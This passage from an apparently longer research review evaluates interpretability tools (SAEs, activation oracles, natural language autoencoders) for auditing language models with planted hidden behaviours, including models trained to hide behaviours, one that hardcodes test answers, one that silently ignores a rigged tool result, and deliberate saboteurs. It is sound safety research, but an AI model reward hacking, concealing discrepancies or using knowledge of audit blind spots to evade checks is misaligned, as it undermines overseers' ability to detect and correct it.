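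In each condition, the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success over all models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
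| Raw text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best auditing tools need no access to the model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. As a group, the five tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type, which had learned its hidden behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing to it. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

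A run counts as a success if at least one guess out of ten is correct, so these rates look better than the same results would in an auditor's report. A run that names the planted behaviour and makes nine false accusations scores the same as one that names only that behaviour.

The design of the SAE tool also limited what it could find. It gave the agent a fixed readout from 50 general prompts, so the agent, unlike the teams in Anthropic's game, could not look at features while the model was doing something suspicious. At each token the tool kept the 50 strongest features, which tend to describe what the prompts have in common. A language model then removed low-level features, such as those for syntax, and discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the cut-off for this filter because it produced the most evidence on a set of development models. But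 the filter might discard tokens like the one in the omelette example, where the revealing feature did not fit with the others.

The SAE did clearly help with one model, which criticises attempts to regulate AI. In the version that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE readout contained features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. If the tool had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 1.5% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence because this example was picked from 56 models, but the features' labels make chance an unlikely explanation. On the same model, the agent succeeded 14 times with an activation oracle, which answers questions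 about activations, and 15 times with each of two of the prompting tools.

Features for AI governance might also be active because someone is asking an AI system about itself. The models with the other 13 planted behaviours are an easy control. If the same features are just as strong in the models that flatter users or invent citations, the prompts are activating them rather than the planted behaviour.

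Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers to the test cases. The SAE listed a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues give this as an example of a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool supplies relevant evidence and the agent fails to turn it into the right hypothesis. A more capable agent might have done better. But the label describes only the kind of task on which the model cheats, and it would fit an honest programming assistant equally well. In the regulation case, a label for the topic was nearly enough, because simply asking about the topic brought out the behaviour.

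### Models that follow a known decision rule

In AuditBench, the agent has to name a behaviour. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to the question of what drives a decision in *Pando*. They trained 720 models to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car with certain attributes, using hidden rules in the form of decision trees. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict further decisions.

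When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that used their internals. When they explained nothing or gave a false rule, gradient-based methods raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also found that the gradient readouts varied with the fields that drove the decision, while the other readouts varied mostly with which fields and values the prompt contained.

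In the bank example, features for income and postcode would both be active on every application, but a gradient could show which one the rule uses. The result matches OpenAI's experience that attribution identified influential features better than differences in activation did.

This evidence comes from unusual models, however. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the published models and found that all of them had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no". Their general chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's score, and one model gave no reasons when asked to justify a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method, which restored much of the lost ability, and ran nine interpretability tools on both versions. The logit lens, which translates an activation into likely next words,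 improved most on the models that had recovered most. Training that damages a model's general abilities can therefore make a tool look less effective than it would on an undamaged model.

### Tools that describe activations in sentences

SAE labels leave the auditor to work out how the active features relate to each other. Two newer methods produce sentences instead. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether the model believes someone is testing it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. It consists of a verbalizer *V*, like the one in the Mythos Preview audit, which turns an activation **x** into a short text *z*, and a reconstructor *R*, which turns the text back into an activation. Training adjusts both to reduce

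$$\|\mathbf{x}-R(z)\|_2^2,\qquad z=V(\mathbf{x})$$

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained to minimise the same reconstruction error as an SAE, but it encodes the activation as a paragraph instead of a list of features. Neither loss has a term for what the model does next. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

Both methods did better than SAEs on planted behaviours:

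| Readout | Task | Success with it | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | AuditBench, opposition to AI regulation | 8 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Activation oracle | The same model | 14 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| SAE, trained on general text | Cause of the behaviours in Anthropic's game, without the training data | Under 3% | Under 3% |
| NLA, trained on general text | The same | 12–15% | Under 3% |

The last two rows use figures from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the natural language autoencoder (NLA) to the answer, and read in the NLA's output that adding chocolate was a known reward-model bias. The NLA did not help the agent find more of the individual behaviours. When the agent could search the pretraining data that contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added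 nothing.

Two details of the experiment make the 12–15% harder to interpret. Under the grading rules, a report could win by citing internal evidence that the model treats its behaviour as a reward-model bias, so a suitable NLA explanation was already close to a winning answer. The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. When it explained an activation from a chocolate omelette, the reward-model flaws it described might have come from those weights rather than from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could make inferences that go beyond the activation. This may not matter for finding out what a model has learned, but it does matter for finding out why the model added the chocolate. One control would be to apply the same verbalizer to the original Claude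 3.5 Haiku while that model writes a chocolate recipe. If the explanations still mention reward models, those mentions come from the verbalizer.

Training also ties these tools to the input. Before the main training, an NLA's verbalizer learns to imitate summaries of the text that each activation came from. Some activation oracles start by learning to reproduce the words just before the activation. As one would expect, NLA explanations sometimes quote the prompt. They also invent details. One described a poem's prompt as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. Statements are more often correct when they describe general themes rather than specifics, or when they recur over several tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely mainly on such statements. But one would also expect recurring themes in a description of the task.

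Another weakness of activation oracles is that the question itself suggests an answer. Rewording a question changed scores by up to 10 percentage points for the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained.

Their work on evaluation awareness shows that the confound between context and format can return in this new form. NLA explanations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations. One explanation that counted as awareness mentioned only that the text was consistent with the benchmark's format. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Making test prompts more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged. But in the published example, the rewriting turned a chemistry question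 with lettered options into a casual message, which changes the layout as well as the realism. Varying layout and realism independently, as Devbunova did for probes, would separate their effects.

NLAs allow a convenient causal test, because an auditor can edit the explanation and turn the edited text back into an activation. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also told it that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token and added the resulting difference to the model's activation. This increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random direction did. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it can't have worked simply by promoting the words of the answer. However, the model's original preference for even numbers depended on small details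 of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Why a planted behaviour may be easier to find

Most planted behaviours come from a short burst of extra training on a narrow subject, which can leave traces throughout the model's activations. Some researchers train models to give clues about a secret word without saying it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple strategy that works on these models. An auditor looks at the concepts active just before the model's answer begins and picks out any that don't appear in the prompt. Similar strategies work on the model from Anthropic's game. But when the bank's model refuses an applicant because of a postcode, the cause is in the prompt with the rest of the application, so there is no concept from outside the prompt to find.

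To test how much the planting method matters, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant the same three harmless behaviours, including a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often, then tried to detect it from unrelated prompts. Activation oracles led to the right behaviour in 41.1% of cases on average, but in only 10.8% for the most realistic method, which worked the behaviour into the model's ordinary training. For new models of a different design, trained on the first models' answers, the average was 16.3%. The oracles mostly received the difference between the trained model's activations and those of its predecessor, which is an easier problem than auditing one model alone.

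Szablewski and colleagues left SAEs out of their main results because they gave so little valid signal in these tests. The evidence that planting makes behaviours easy to read therefore comes mostly from other tools, on models of about a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues found that damage from training can also make a behaviour harder to read. When they re-examined 19 models of the same kind, the logit lens worked better on those that had stayed closer to the original model. No single correction applies, because a score from one set of models with planted behaviours may be too high or too low for a model that acquired its behaviour naturally.

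Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They had an AI investigator search models' responses to real user prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters to *a* and *b* reduced this to 1 in 30, so the misleading names caused the error. The known answer in this method is how much a particular edit changes the behaviour, rather than which behaviour was planted.

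The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Opus could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or an NLA on the model that had produced the transcript. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The result held for two audited models and for predictors from three companies, and it still held after Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to improve the prompts and settings. Several of the researchers had helped build the tools they were testing, so they had little reason to want this outcome.

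The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were already visible in the transcript. Opus needed the connection between them, and the NLA's output explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The test has limits that matter particularly for SAEs. Opus saw only the top 15 active features at each token it chose, so a decision variable with weaker activation would not have been listed. Karvonen and colleagues also let Opus read features but not ablate or steer them, so the result counts against using readouts alone, but not against using an SAE to choose features for an intervention. The behaviours were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, and a good reader can often guess their causes.

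### How Anthropic uses these readouts before release

When Anthropic uses interpretability tools to audit a model before release, the findings are harder to check. For the system cards of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, it looked for suspicions of being tested, reasoning about a grader and negative emotions that the model does not put into words. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the cards present most such examples with caveats because nobody knows the right answer.

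Some published cases include independent checks. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version answered an English message in Russian. NLA explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before the message mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply, which ruled out the most obvious cue. The explanations also led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The researchers could check these examples directly, without deciding whether the NLA was right about the model's thoughts.

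SAE features played a more direct role in another case from the same audit. The auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the auditors inferred that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. They then used an attribution graph, which estimates the effects of SAE features on an answer from gradients. A feature for numbers ending in 91 had been active since the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for 92 on the tool's output. The model had apparently worked out the answer itself and relied on that. The graph is much better evidence of what drove the answer than a list of active features, but it is still an estimate, which could be tested by ablating the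 "91" feature.

Other claims have no causal test to support them. For Claude Mythos Preview, an NLA suggested that the model had added a line of code to mislead a grader, but the related experiment with odd and even numbers used a different model and task. The features from the two training episodes mentioned earlier also lack a causal test.

Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, discuss what their negative result means for system cards. A system card may state that a model viewed getting around its permissions as legitimate. This claim about the model's belief reassures a reader only if the model would have behaved differently had it seen the act as illegitimate, and a readout gives little evidence of that. Auditors also often take the readout after the model has acted, when a representation of past deception may look much like an intention to deceive. Most of the case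 studies don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it's hard to tell how much the tools added. Karvonen and colleagues think the readouts are still worth having, but that causal claims based on them are only suggestive until someone has changed the prompt or the activations and measured the result.

Adding the transcript-only comparison would take little work. In the confidence-interval case described earlier, the model's written reasoning alone would probably have suggested concealment.

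Anthropic has also tested its audits as a whole on planted behaviours. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, the agent it developed for assessing Claude 4 found 7 of 10. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an automated agent examined five models. They identified all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Two harmless models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since an audit that flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. Anthropic had also not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the test did not cover the situation in which auditors would most need to read a model's activations.
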